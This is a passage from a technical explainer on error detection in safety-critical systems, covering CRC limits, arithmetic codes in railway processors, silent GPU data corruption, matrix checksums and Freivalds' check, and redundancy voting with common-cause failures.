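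The method infers the number of undetected errors from the number of detected ones. This works if the corruption is varied enough for the CRC to catch nearly all of it. If a broken device adds the same error pattern to every message, and that pattern is a codeword, the receiver detects no errors and the limit on errors never takes effect.

### What voids the guarantee

A code's distance refers to flips in the bits that the receiver checks. Many systems transform the bits between the cable and the check, so one flip on the cable can become several.

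Bit stuffing can break a CRC's guarantee. The CAN bus, a network designed for cars, inserts a bit of the opposite value after five equal bits in a row, and the receiver removes it. If a flip breaks up one such run, the receiver keeps the extra bit as data. If a second flip creates a false run elsewhere, the receiver deletes a real data bit. The message has the right length again, but every bit between the two places has moved by one position. A CRC with a nominal distance of 6 can therefore miss two flips. According to Koopman and colleagues, ARINC 825, the aviation version of CAN, was specified with a distance of 6 and no mention of this problem. Adding another CRC to the data lowered the fraction of missed errors in their simulations but left the distance at 2. On the autopilot link, where double flips occur about 10⁻⁶ times per hour, missing one in a thousand of them would use up the allowance.

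Sometimes two layers give stronger detection together instead. ARINC 629, an older aviation network, adds a parity bit to every 16-bit word and a checksum to the whole message. An error must change at least two words to get past the checksum and flip at least two bits in each changed word to get past the parity bits. The combination therefore reaches a distance of 4, even with a simple additive checksum, which is weaker than a CRC.

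A length field in the message creates a different weakness. One flipped bit in that field makes the receiver look for the check bits in the wrong place, and if the bits there happen to match, it accepts a truncated message. The distance is then 1. FlexRay, another network for cars, gives the header its own CRC in a fixed position, so the receiver can verify the length before using it.

Encryption is the most common transformation and one of the most destructive. With many ciphers, one flipped bit in the encrypted message scrambles a whole block of the decrypted one. If the sender encrypts the check bits together with the data, Koopman and colleagues advise assuming a distance of 1. The autopilot's 10-bit CRC would then miss about one corrupted message in 1,024. That is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ undetected corrupted messages per hour, 360,000 times the limit. The rate for the 32-bit random check would stay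 at 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, because its guarantee doesn't depend on distance.

Doebbert and colleagues report that safety engineers still disagree about how to combine encryption with error-detecting codes, because some ciphers destroy the pattern of independent bit flips and others preserve it. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) warns that encrypting a message can make it secure but remove the guarantee behind its SIL, and proposes designing for the worst possible bit error rate, 0.5. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a wireless stop button built on a protocol of this kind, with the encryption in a layer below the safety checks.

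Bit flips in memory may be related. A particle that strikes between two rows and two columns can flip four neighbouring cells, whose bits may be hundreds of positions apart in the stored data. A CRC can still guarantee detection if they are close enough. The Ethernet CRC has a distance of 6 for up to 268 data bits, so it detects any five or fewer flips within a span of that length, even in a much longer block. With rows of 256 bits and no interleaving, the four flips lie within 258 bits of one another, so the CRC always catches them. If the memory interleaves its rows or uses spare ones, the designer has to work out the spacing again.

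Errors in switches, routers and processors are even harder to characterize. A cable's noise, reflections and drifting signal levels can be measured, but Koopman and colleagues argue that nobody can determine the probabilities of particular error patterns in a complex chip. A faulty switch might mix up two messages, repeat an old block of memory or change the same bits every time. In their example, the panel connects directly to the autopilot computers, and they say that bit error rate tests would not have been enough if there had been a switch in between. They also warn against assuming that the errors are random. For example, three bits are all zero with probability 1/8 only if each is zero half the time and independently of the others. At best, a code detects errors from such hardware as often as a random check would, and it may miss a particular pattern every time.

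A device may also damage the data and then compute new check bits from it, and no code on the link can detect that. Nor can the code detect a bit that flips inside a computer before it sends its message, as Airbus suspects happened on Flight 1230. In *Coverage and the Use of Cyclic Redundancy Codes in Ultra-Dependable Systems*, Paulitsch, Black and colleagues (2005) found CRCs used in systems that violated such assumptions, including the assumptions that errors are independent and that the network between sender and receiver is passive. They concluded that the resulting dependability predictions were too optimistic, and they recommend changing the system's architecture instead of relying on the code.

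### The dispute over independent flips

For years, standards committees defended the independent bit-flip model because other models were complicated and assuming a very high bit error rate seemed pessimistic enough. In *Enhancement of safety communication model* (2022), Schiller, who helps write the IEC standard, Judd and colleagues argue that the model cannot adequately describe several kinds of error, and that the spread of encryption in lower network layers makes this urgent.

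With independent bit flips at the pessimistic rate of 10⁻², the seven-bit code from the previous section fails to detect errors in 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ of all messages. If a single fault scrambles the whole message, the code misses it 11.7% of the time, about 17,000 times as often. No plausible bit error rate in the independent-flip model would reproduce that miss rate.

Schiller and colleagues add a second kind of fault, which hits a continuous stretch of the message and makes every error pattern within that stretch equally likely. An amendment to the standard, IEC (2024), adopts the idea:

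$$P_{\text{total}} = \max_{0\le p\le p_{\max}} P(p)\,(1-q) \;+\; \max_{0\le p\le 0.5} P(p)\,q$$

Here *q* is the probability that such a fault hits a message, and *p*_max is the highest bit error rate that independent noise can cause. The first term is the old calculation. In the second, *p* goes up to ½, because a stretch of random bits can contain any number of flips. A proper code does worst on a fully scrambled message, so its second maximum is about 2⁻ʳ, regardless of the code's distance. The designer can use existing mathematics and only needs to estimate *q*.

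If a link uses a 32-bit proper CRC and the whole SIL 3 share of 10⁻⁹ per hour is allocated to scrambled messages, the link can have at most 10⁻⁹ / 2⁻³², or about four, such faults per hour. Without a cap like the one in OPC UA Safety, the designer has to show that the link stays within this limit, which may be hard on a network that nobody has characterised.

IEC's amendment lists errors that the old model of independent bit flips at a probability of 10⁻² misses, including bursts, overwritten data, shifted bits, wrong lengths, and flips that occur before the receiver removes stuffed bits or decrypts. It concludes that the old model is not pessimistic enough unless the designer shows that the network produces no other kind of error. But the new model appears in an annex that is only guidance, while the mandatory annex still recommends the old one unless another proves more suitable. Designers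 can therefore still follow the standard using a calculation that the amendment describes as insufficient.

The new model also assumes randomness, but over a stretch of bits instead of bit by bit. It covers encryption well, since a scrambled block looks random. It is no better than the old model at covering a broken chip that keeps producing the same wrong pattern.

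## Can a computation be checked as a message can?

A CRC protects a number only until a program computes with it. In the seven-bit code described earlier, 0001011 and 0010110 are both codewords. As ordinary binary numbers they are 11 and 22, but their sum, 33, is 0100001, which leaves a remainder of 110, so the check would reject a correct addition. Programs therefore usually strip off the check bits, compute, and attach new ones to the result, which means the CRC cannot detect a fault in the arithmetic. Detecting such faults with a code requires one in which correct arithmetic on codewords produces another codeword.

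### Arithmetic codes

An AN code stores each number N as the product A × N, where A is a fixed constant. With A = 7, a program stores 5 as 35 and 2 as 14. Adding them gives 49, which is again a multiple of 7, and dividing by 7 gives the right answer. The computer can check any value at any point by dividing it by 7 and looking for a remainder. (Multiplication needs an extra step, because 35 × 14 contains the factor 7 twice and the program has to divide one of them out.)

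A program can multiply each value by a constant A, such as 7, and later check that the result is still a multiple of A. A single flipped bit changes a number by a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 7, so the check catches every single-bit error. If the lowest bit of 49 flips, for example, the result is 48, which leaves a remainder of 6. Two flips can go undetected. In binary, 35 is 100011, and flipping the first and fourth bits from the right gives 101010, which is 42, so the program reads 6 instead of 5. If an error replaces the value with a random number, that number is a multiple of A about once in A times, so the usual estimate of the miss probability is 1/A. Real systems use a much larger constant than 7.

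The remainder test misses some errors. Suppose the program should add 5 and 2 but fetches a 3 from the wrong address instead of the 2. It computes 35 + 21 = 56, which is a multiple of 7, so the check accepts it. Subtracting instead of adding gives 21, which also passes. An ANB code detects both mistakes by giving each variable its own signature B, a number between 0 and A, and adding it to the stored value. If 5 has signature 1 and 2 has signature 2, the program stores them as 36 and 16. Their sum is 52, which leaves the expected remainder of 1 + 2 = 3 when divided by 7. If the 3 has signature 4, it is stored as 25, and fetching it by mistake gives 61, which leaves 5. Subtracting gives 20, which leaves 6.

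A value can also be out of date. Suppose the second variable was 4 in the previous cycle, stored as 30, and the computer failed to overwrite it with 2. The old value has the right signature, so 36 + 30 = 66 leaves the expected remainder of 3, and the program reads 9 instead of 7. An ANBD code adds a time stamp D that changes every cycle. If D was 0 in the last cycle and is 1 now, the new values are 37 and 17, and their sum should leave a remainder of 5. Using the old 30 gives 67, which leaves a remainder of 4. Schiffel (2011) compared five arithmetic codes in *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes* and found that only ANBD codes detect all of these errors.

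Railways have used these codes since the 1980s. Dollé (2007), a Siemens engineer writing in the magazine *Le Rail*, describes the vital coded processor, which a consortium developed for SACEM, the train control system on line A of the Paris regional express network. The processor stores each variable as its plain value and a control part that combines a remainder, a signature and a time stamp. A separate program computes each output's expected signature in advance from the source code. At the end of every cycle, a fail-safe device compares the expected and actual signatures and, if they differ, sets all outputs to their restrictive state. A compiler's mistake in translating source code into machine instructions also changes the signature, so Siemens can use an ordinary commercial compiler.

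In Siemens's systems A is around 10¹⁴, so a wrong value passes the comparison with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. According to Dollé, this lets the whole train control system on New York's Canarsie Line stay below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² per hour for the coded processor alone and 10⁻⁹ once transmission between train and track is included, so nearly all the remaining risk is in the transmission. With a miss probability of 10⁻¹⁴, the processor could produce 100 wrong values an hour and still achieve 10⁻¹², which is why Dollé can describe its safety as independent of the hardware's reliability.

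### Where the 1/A estimate failed

*Experiences with Software-based Soft-Error Mitigation Using AN-Codes* (Hoffmann, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2016) describes the use of an arithmetic code to protect a voter, a routine that compares the results of three copies of a program and picks the majority value. The researchers had used it in the flight control of a small quadrotor drone. The code should detect any error with fewer bit flips than its Hamming distance, but some of these errors passed undetected in simulation. Schiffel had measured similar discrepancies, which Hoffmann and colleagues traced to several causes.

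One cause was the choice of A. Hoffmann and colleagues computed the distance for every 16-bit constant and found values from 1 to 6 with no simple pattern, although the literature had recommended large primes. The prime 58,831 has a distance of 3, while 58,659, which is not prime, has a distance of 6. The constant 58,368 has a distance of only 2. It equals 1,024 × 57, and 9 × 57 is 513, or 1000000001 in binary, so nine times the constant has only two 1 bits, and two flips can turn a stored 0 into a stored 9. Schiffel found that 2,147,483,647 does much worse than other primes of its size. It equals 2³¹ − 1, so a flip that adds 2³¹ and another that subtracts 1 change the stored value by exactly A. The constant 7, which is 8 − 1, has the same weakness.

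The second cause was unused space in the computer's words. Suppose a program encodes the numbers 0 to 15 by multiplying them by A = 7. The largest stored value is 105, but a byte can hold up to 255. The number 1 is stored as 7, or 00000111, and flipping two of its bits can give 10000101, which is 133, or 7 × 19. This passes the check because 133 is divisible by 7, but 19 is outside the range 0 to 15, and a program that keeps only its last four bits reads 3. For A = 251, the estimate 1/A is about 0.4%, but 1.3% of double flips passed the check. After Hoffmann and colleagues added a test that rejects values above the largest legal one, less than 0.0015% passed.

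The other two causes involved the processor. To make a decision, the processor compares two numbers and stores the outcome in a single bit, which the next instruction reads to jump to the right part of the program. No arithmetic code protects the bit between the two instructions. In one example, the three copies deliver 2, 3 and 2, and the voter should choose 2. If the bit flips before the jump, the voter treats the second and third values as equal, combines their signatures, and returns a correctly encoded 4, which none of the copies had computed. A check on the size of the signature catches this error. The last cause was that the compiler had left old but correctly encoded values in the processor's registers, where a wrong jump could pick them up. Clearing the registers beforehand solved the problem.

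Hoffmann and colleagues then repeated the tests on an emulated processor. They flipped every relevant bit at every step and, in the double-flip tests, every pair of bits within a register.

| Voter | Flips per experiment | Experiments | Undetected wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1 | 8,936 | 1,409 |
| Encoded and repaired | 1 | 21,432 | 0 |
| Encoded and repaired, A = 58,659 | 2 | 120,720 | 0 |
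| Encoded and repaired, A = 58,368 | 2 | 120,720 | 77 |

Testing every case mattered because silent failures were rare. The flipped comparison bit caused 12 of them in more than 8,000 experiments, so a random sample of 100 would have missed them all about 87% of the time. Exhaustive testing was possible only because the voter has just 92 machine instructions. For three to five flips, Hoffmann and colleagues had to sample, covering between 16% and 0.04% of the cases. They found no failures in these samples but note that this does not prove there are none. A fault deep inside a real chip may also flip more bits than an emulator's fault model allows.

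### Silent data corruption in data centres

Arithmetic codes are too slow for most neural networks. Hoffmann and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 100,000 times for a system that encodes programs while they run, and up to 1,000 times for one that encodes them beforehand. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, a network that takes 50 milliseconds per image would take 50 seconds. Schiffel knew of no arithmetic code that directly supports floating-point numbers, which most networks use to represent fractions.

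The chips that run neural networks sometimes produce wrong results without raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory does not prevent it, because the fault is in the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) notes that Google traced such errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation.

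Large training runs provide rates of silent corruption per GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for one hour). Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). That is one in about 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one in 1.9 million. The two rates, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour, are close, considering that the companies used different detection methods. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, in a training job on 32,000 GPUs, but that count combines silent corruption with numerical problems.

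These figures include only the errors that someone noticed. A chip in a train or a car may work under quite different conditions, but if it had the same error rate and nothing checked its results, its rate of undetected errors would be several hundred times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A check that missed one error in a thousand would reduce the rate to between 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

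The errors occur in uneven patterns that neither an average rate nor the independent bit-flip model describes. The 18 incidents at ByteDance came from 13 GPUs, and Lei and colleagues identified all of them as permanent faults. They ran one product on a faulty GPU 920,000 times and saw only three different wrong answers. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. On that GPU, errors appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

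Testing the chips in advance can miss many defects. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and reports that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. Lei and colleagues credit hardware diagnostics with finding about 70%, so the result depends on the test. Only a quarter of the faults in the ByteDance study had appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculation that had raised the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. A test before each journey, like the one that protected the autopilot's CRC checker, could easily miss a fault that rare.

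### Checksums for a matrix product

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry of the product C = AB is the sum of a row of A multiplied, number by number, by a column of B. (From here on, A and B are matrices, not the constant and signature of an arithmetic code.) In a network layer, one matrix holds the weights and the other the inputs. *Calibrating the Checksum* credits Huang and Abraham (1984) with the idea of checking the product as a whole. For example,

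$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

To check the columns, the computer adds up the columns of A, giving (4, 6), and multiplies this row by B, giving (62, 72). These match the column sums of C, 19 + 43 and 22 + 50, as they must. To check the rows, it multiplies A by the row sums of B, 11 and 15, giving 41 and 93, which match the row sums of C. If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the sums of the second column and second row are both 4 too high. The error must be where that column and row cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

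Some errors cancel out. If two entries in one row are wrong by +1 and −1, and the entries below them by −1 and +1, every row and column sum is still correct. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second set of sums that multiply the first entry by 1, the second by 2, and so on. In exact arithmetic, an error in C must then change at least nine entries to pass every check. On a GPU, the method corrected every injected pair of errors and increased the computing time by 24% to 37%. No checksum helps if a weight is already wrong when the computer adds up the columns, because the sums then include the wrong weight.

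Rounding is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100 each time, but adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 gives 101. A checksum adds the same numbers in a different order, so the two results can differ even on hardware that is working correctly. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses any error smaller than that. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. Lei and colleagues explain that its rounding errors easily exceed a tolerance designed for 32-bit numbers, causing many false alarms.

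Their own system uses the more precise registers in which GPUs add up products, and treats a checksum mismatch only as a possible error. To check, it repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. This took 0.86% of the computing time on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. After the system was deployed, other methods found only one more case of corruption in training. Repeating calculations removes false alarms, but the system never repeats a calculation whose error is too small to exceed the checksum's tolerance. That tolerance has to cover rounding across a whole row, so a single entry could be wrong by the full tolerance and still pass.

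Mathematicians have worked out how large an undetected error can be on analogue hardware. Some experimental chips multiply matrices inside the memory, using physical quantities such as currents, so every output is noisy. Suppose *n* outputs should add up to zero, and noise can change each by up to δ. The sum can then be off by *n*δ on a chip with no fault, so the check has to accept that much. If a fault raises one output by a further 2*n*δ while noise lowers the sum by *n*δ, the sum is *n*δ and the fault goes undetected.

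The detection threshold falls, at best, in inverse proportion to the number of checks. In *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied linear codes in which *m* of the *n* outputs are checks and *m* divides *n*. They proved that the threshold above which such a code is guaranteed to detect any single error must be at least 2*n*/*m* times the noise. With 128 outputs, one check guarantees detection only above 256 times the noise, and two checks above 128 times. Reaching 8 times the noise requires 32 checks, a quarter of all outputs. Ron Roth had already constructed codes that achieve these thresholds, so the limit cannot be improved.

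### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether a matrix C is the product AB. The computer chooses a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares C*r* with A(B*r*), which are equal if C is AB. The check needs less arithmetic than computing AB because it never multiplies two matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of computing AB takes a billion multiplications, while the check's three matrix-vector products take three million.

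In the example above, suppose the chip returned 54 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), B*r* is (6, 8) and A(B*r*) is (22, 50), but C*r* is (22, 54), so the check detects the error. With *r* = (1, 0), the check tests only the first column, which is correct, and accepts the product. The check detects the error for two of the four possible vectors.

The general proof, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives it, is short. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero, say in row *j* and column *i*. Fix all the random bits except the one that multiplies column *i*. If that bit changes from 0 to 1, entry *j* of D*r* changes by exactly the non-zero entry, so it cannot be zero in both cases. The check therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most ½. Repeating it *k* times with new random vectors gives

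$$\text{miss probability} \le 2^{-k}.$$

Ten trials miss at most one wrong product in 1,024, and thirty miss at most one in a billion.

The bound holds for every possible wrong product because the check uses random vectors. A CRC with ten check bits also misses about one error in 1,024, but only if the errors are suitably random. If a broken chip always adds the same codeword to a message, the CRC never detects it. Freivalds' check assumes nothing about the error, so it works equally well on a GPU that returns the same three wrong answers. The simple row checksum is the same calculation with *r* fixed as all ones, so it always misses errors that cancel in the sum, which a random *r* catches at least half the time.

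The random vector *r* has to be independent of the error in the product C. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for auditing language models, notes that the bound applies to a fixed wrong product, so the computer should choose *r* after it has computed C. If the random number generator is stuck at zero, the check will accept every product. The bound also assumes that the check itself is calculated correctly, which may not hold if a faulty GPU checks its own work.

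The bound also needs exact arithmetic. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested the check with 32-bit floating-point numbers by putting a single wrong entry into the product. When the error was smaller than the rounding tolerance, the check never detected it, even with 20 random vectors. Using more vectors doesn't help, because every trial has the same tolerance.

One solution is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers. Many operators already store the weights of language models as 8-bit integers to save memory, and the products are then exact. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes SProbe, a program that checks such products on a GPU using remainders after division by prime numbers. It provably misses a wrong product with probability at most ((N − 1)/p)³, where N is the size of the matrix and p is a prime. If N were 4,096 and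 p about two billion, this would be less than 10⁻¹⁷. The bound is this low because the check uses larger random numbers. According to *Maverick* (2026), if the random entries come from a set of q values in suitable exact arithmetic, a single trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/q, instead of ½.

The saving depends on the shape of the calculation. *Kernel Contracts* found that the check takes relatively less computation as the matrices grow. With ten trials and matrices of size 4,096, it needs about 0.7% as many multiplications as the product itself. But if a network processes one input vector at a time, the check takes as much computation as the calculation, as *Maverick* points out. A designer could multiply the weights by a random vector once and reuse the result, but then an error that escapes detection once will escape every time it recurs. The check also covers only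 matrix products, so the other functions that networks apply between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, need separate checks.

Some systems check only part of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* lets an auditor demand proofs for randomly chosen parts of a run, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. If a fault affects one of 80 parts and the auditor samples ten, the auditor has a one in eight chance of checking the faulty part. Sampling at this rate may deter a company from secretly running a cheaper model over thousands of requests, but it would miss most isolated hardware faults.

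### A correct calculation with a wrong answer

All of these methods compare a calculation with its specification. For the vital coded processor, the specification is the source code, and Dollé states that the processor cannot protect against mistakes in it. The Paris operator, RATP, therefore checked the SACEM software mathematically against a formal description of what it was supposed to do. The check found about twenty design errors, which the coded processor would have executed as written.

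Siemens later wrote such descriptions before the software. In Dollé's simplified example, a train inside a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. The train and the zone are each represented as a stretch of track, so the brake must come on whenever the two overlap. The program compares the ends of the two stretches, and eight small proofs show that it gives the right answer in every case.

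No such description exists for recognising a person in a camera image, so these checks use a trained network's own weights as the specification. When working hardware computes a valid but wrong output, C*r* equals A(B*r*) in every layer and for every random vector. Freivalds' check accepts the result however many trials it runs, so *m_v* is 1, as it was for a code on the link.

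## What does voting among identical units guarantee?

A system can also catch wrong results by giving the same job to several identical units, called replicas, and comparing their outputs. The comparison covers every part of a unit, including circuits that no code or checksum protects. If two replicas disagree, there is an error, but the comparison does not show which replica is wrong. With three replicas, a voter (a circuit or program that compares the outputs) can pass on the value that at least two share.

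### Two out of three

Suppose each replica is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if at least two replicas are wrong. A particular pair is wrong while the third replica is right with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs. All three are wrong with probability *p*³. The total is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If *p* is 10⁻⁴, the vote fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁸, while a single unit fails more than 3,000 times as often. If *p* is ½, the vote also fails with probability ½, so voting gains nothing. If *p* is above ½, voting makes failure more likely. When each replica is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

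*p* depends on how long a failed replica can stay in service. A computer that fails once in 100,000 hours has a *p* of 10⁻⁴ over a ten-hour flight, so the vote fails about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, three times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. If nobody checks for failed replicas for 1,000 hours, *p* rises to 10⁻² and the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The first failure doesn't change the voted output, so the voter has to report disagreements as well as resolve them.

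### Choosing M and N

An M-out-of-N system works as long as at least M of its N units work. It fails when N − M + 1 or more units fail, so

$$P = \sum_{k=N-M+1}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k} \approx \binom{N}{N-M+1}\,p^{\,N-M+1}.$$

The approximation holds for small *p*. A two-out-of-four system, for example, fails with probability of about 4*p*³.

A press with an emergency stop can fail by continuing to run when someone opens the guard, which is an undetected error, or by stopping for no reason, which is lost service. Suppose a single unit fails in each way with probability 10⁻⁴.

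| Arrangement | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| One-out-of-two (either unit can stop the press) | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two-out-of-two (both units must agree to stop it) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The two arrangements with two units use the same hardware and differ only in the rule for combining the outputs. One-out-of-two improves safety but causes more false stops, and two-out-of-two does the reverse. Adding a third unit allows a large improvement in both safety and false stops. Safety engineers in the Norwegian oil industry calculate both effects, as "loss of safety" and "loss of production", using the method in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010).

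An emergency stop may go months without being used, so a unit can fail long before anyone needs it. If a unit fails at a rate λ and a technician tests it every *T* hours, it is out of order for an average fraction λ*T*/2 of the time. A unit that fails once in 44 million hours and is tested yearly therefore has an average *p* of 10⁻⁴. But if the technician tests all three units on the same day, their probabilities of having failed rise together until the next test. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide to these calculations, corrects for this by multiplying the result for a pair of failures by 4/3, so the two-out-of-three figure becomes 4 × 10⁻⁸. Testing the units in turn, one every four months, still gives each a yearly test and lowers the figure to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

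### Agreeing on a wrong value

A vote masks an error, so the correct value still comes out and service continues. A comparison between two units only detects an error, and the system must then stop or switch to something else. The formulas above count every double failure as a wrong output, which is too pessimistic when outputs can take many values, because a comparison misses an error only if both units produce the same wrong value.

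Suppose each unit errs with probability *p* and then picks one of *m* wrong values, all equally likely. Both err with probability *p*², and the second picks the same value as the first with probability 1/*m*, so

$$P(\text{two units agree wrongly}) = \frac{p^2}{m}.$$

A 16-bit output has 65,535 possible wrong values, so with a *p* of 10⁻⁴, two given units produce the same wrong value with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. Three units contain three pairs, so a two-out-of-three vote delivers a wrong value with probability of about 4.6 × 10⁻¹³. At least two units are wrong with probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but in nearly all of those cases the three outputs all differ, and the voter can report that it has no majority. With a yes-or-no output, *m* is 1 and any two wrong units agree.

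This calculation assumes that the units err independently and that all wrong values are equally likely. Broken hardware often violates the second assumption. The faulty GPU at ByteDance, for example, kept returning the same three wrong answers. If two broken units each independently return zero 90% of the time, they agree at least 81% of the time, however many values the output could take.

*Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) analyses voting when there are few possible outputs. It was written for programs developed by separate teams, but the mathematics applies to any independent units. The paper proposes consensus voting, in which the voter picks the most common answer even without a majority and breaks ties at random. If 11 units choose among three possible answers and split 5–3–3, majority voting gives no result,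 whereas consensus voting picks the answer with five votes.

They proved that this improves with more units only if each unit is right often enough. Let *r* be the number of possible outputs and *s* the probability that a unit gives the correct one. If the wrong outputs are equally likely, each appears with probability (1 − *s*)/(*r* − 1). The correct output is the most likely one when *s* is larger than this, which simplifies to

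$$s > \frac{1}{r}.$$

Adding units moves the probability of a correct vote toward 1 if each unit's accuracy is above the threshold, and lowers it if accuracy is below. With three possible outputs, the threshold is one third. If units are right 40% of the time, the vote is correct 45% of the time with five units and 53% with fifteen. If they are right 30% of the time, the vote is correct 28% of the time with five units and 24% with fifteen.

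Consensus voting gives more correct answers than ordinary majority voting but gives up error detection. With the fifteen units that are right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 21% of the time, wrong 10%, and has no result 69%. Consensus voting always has a result, which is right 53% of the time and wrong 47%. McAllister and colleagues justify the random tie-break on the condition that a wrong answer is no worse for the system than no answer. This condition does not hold for a fail-safe system such as a railway signal.

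The threshold also depends on the wrong outputs being equally likely. In one of their simulations, five units were each right 95% of the time and had four possible outputs, and the vote failed 0.006% of the time. With eleven possible outputs, but one wrong output accounting for 99.9% of the errors, it failed 0.116% of the time, the same rate as with only two possible outputs. They also tested units of unequal quality. In one set of five, the best unit failed once in 100,000 cases, while a majority vote of all five failed about 47 times as often because three weak units could outvote the best one.

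### Shared causes

Replicas share a design, a building, a power supply and often a maintenance crew, so a single cause can make several of them fail together. This is called a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a fire at an oil and gas facility during which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. The same hydraulic unit powered all of them, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in the lines.

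The most widely used way to include such failures is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a unit's failures that have a shared cause. The model treats this fraction as if there were only one unit, and the rest as independent. For two-out-of-three,

$$P \approx 3\,[(1-\beta)\,p]^2 + \beta p.$$

With *p* = 10⁻⁴ and β = 5%, the independent term is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ and the shared term is 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 170 times the original 3 × 10⁻⁸. The three replicas are only 20 times better than one, and no arrangement can improve on a single unit by more than a factor of 1/β.

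Adding replicas shrinks only the independent term. If one working unit is enough, going from two replicas to three reduces that term from 9 × 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁻¹³, but the total stays at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The shared term comes from what the units have in common, so a fourth identical unit doesn't reduce it either. Identical networks produce the same valid but wrong outputs, just as identical programs have the same bugs, so β is 1 for these errors and voting doesn't help.

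Separating cables and cabinets reduces the shared term by lowering β. Testing the units at staggered times also reduces it, because the next test of any unit then reveals a shared failure. According to The 61508 Association, staggered testing divides the shared term by the number of units, provided that technicians test all the units as soon as they find a fault in one. For three units, the term falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

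Engineers usually estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has 37 questions, such as whether the signal cables of redundant channels follow separate routes. The answers add up to a score, which gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for controllers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that the standard does not explain where the scores come from. Hauge and colleagues call the method coarse because a designer can separate redundant components better without changing β.

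Field data give higher values. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and found a β of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. The value was highest for fire dampers. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic.

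β is hard to estimate even with good records. Among 346 level transmitters, the reviewers found 54 dangerous failures that had gone unnoticed until a test or a demand. Thirteen of them came from three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each shared event as a double failure gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third method estimates the probability that a particular neighbour fails too, and gives 18% if a shared cause can reach groups of nine. The reviewers also counted simultaneous failures of similar devices that did not back each other up, which tends to raise the estimates. In the two-out-of-three example, a β between 13% and 24% gives a shared term between 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the uncertainty in β affects the result far more than the whole independent term does.

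The model assumes that a shared cause disables every replica, but in these records two of the three events hit only two transmitters. Extra replicas can help against such partial failures, though they would not have helped against the event that disabled nine transmitters. Some versions of the model include correction factors for partial failures.

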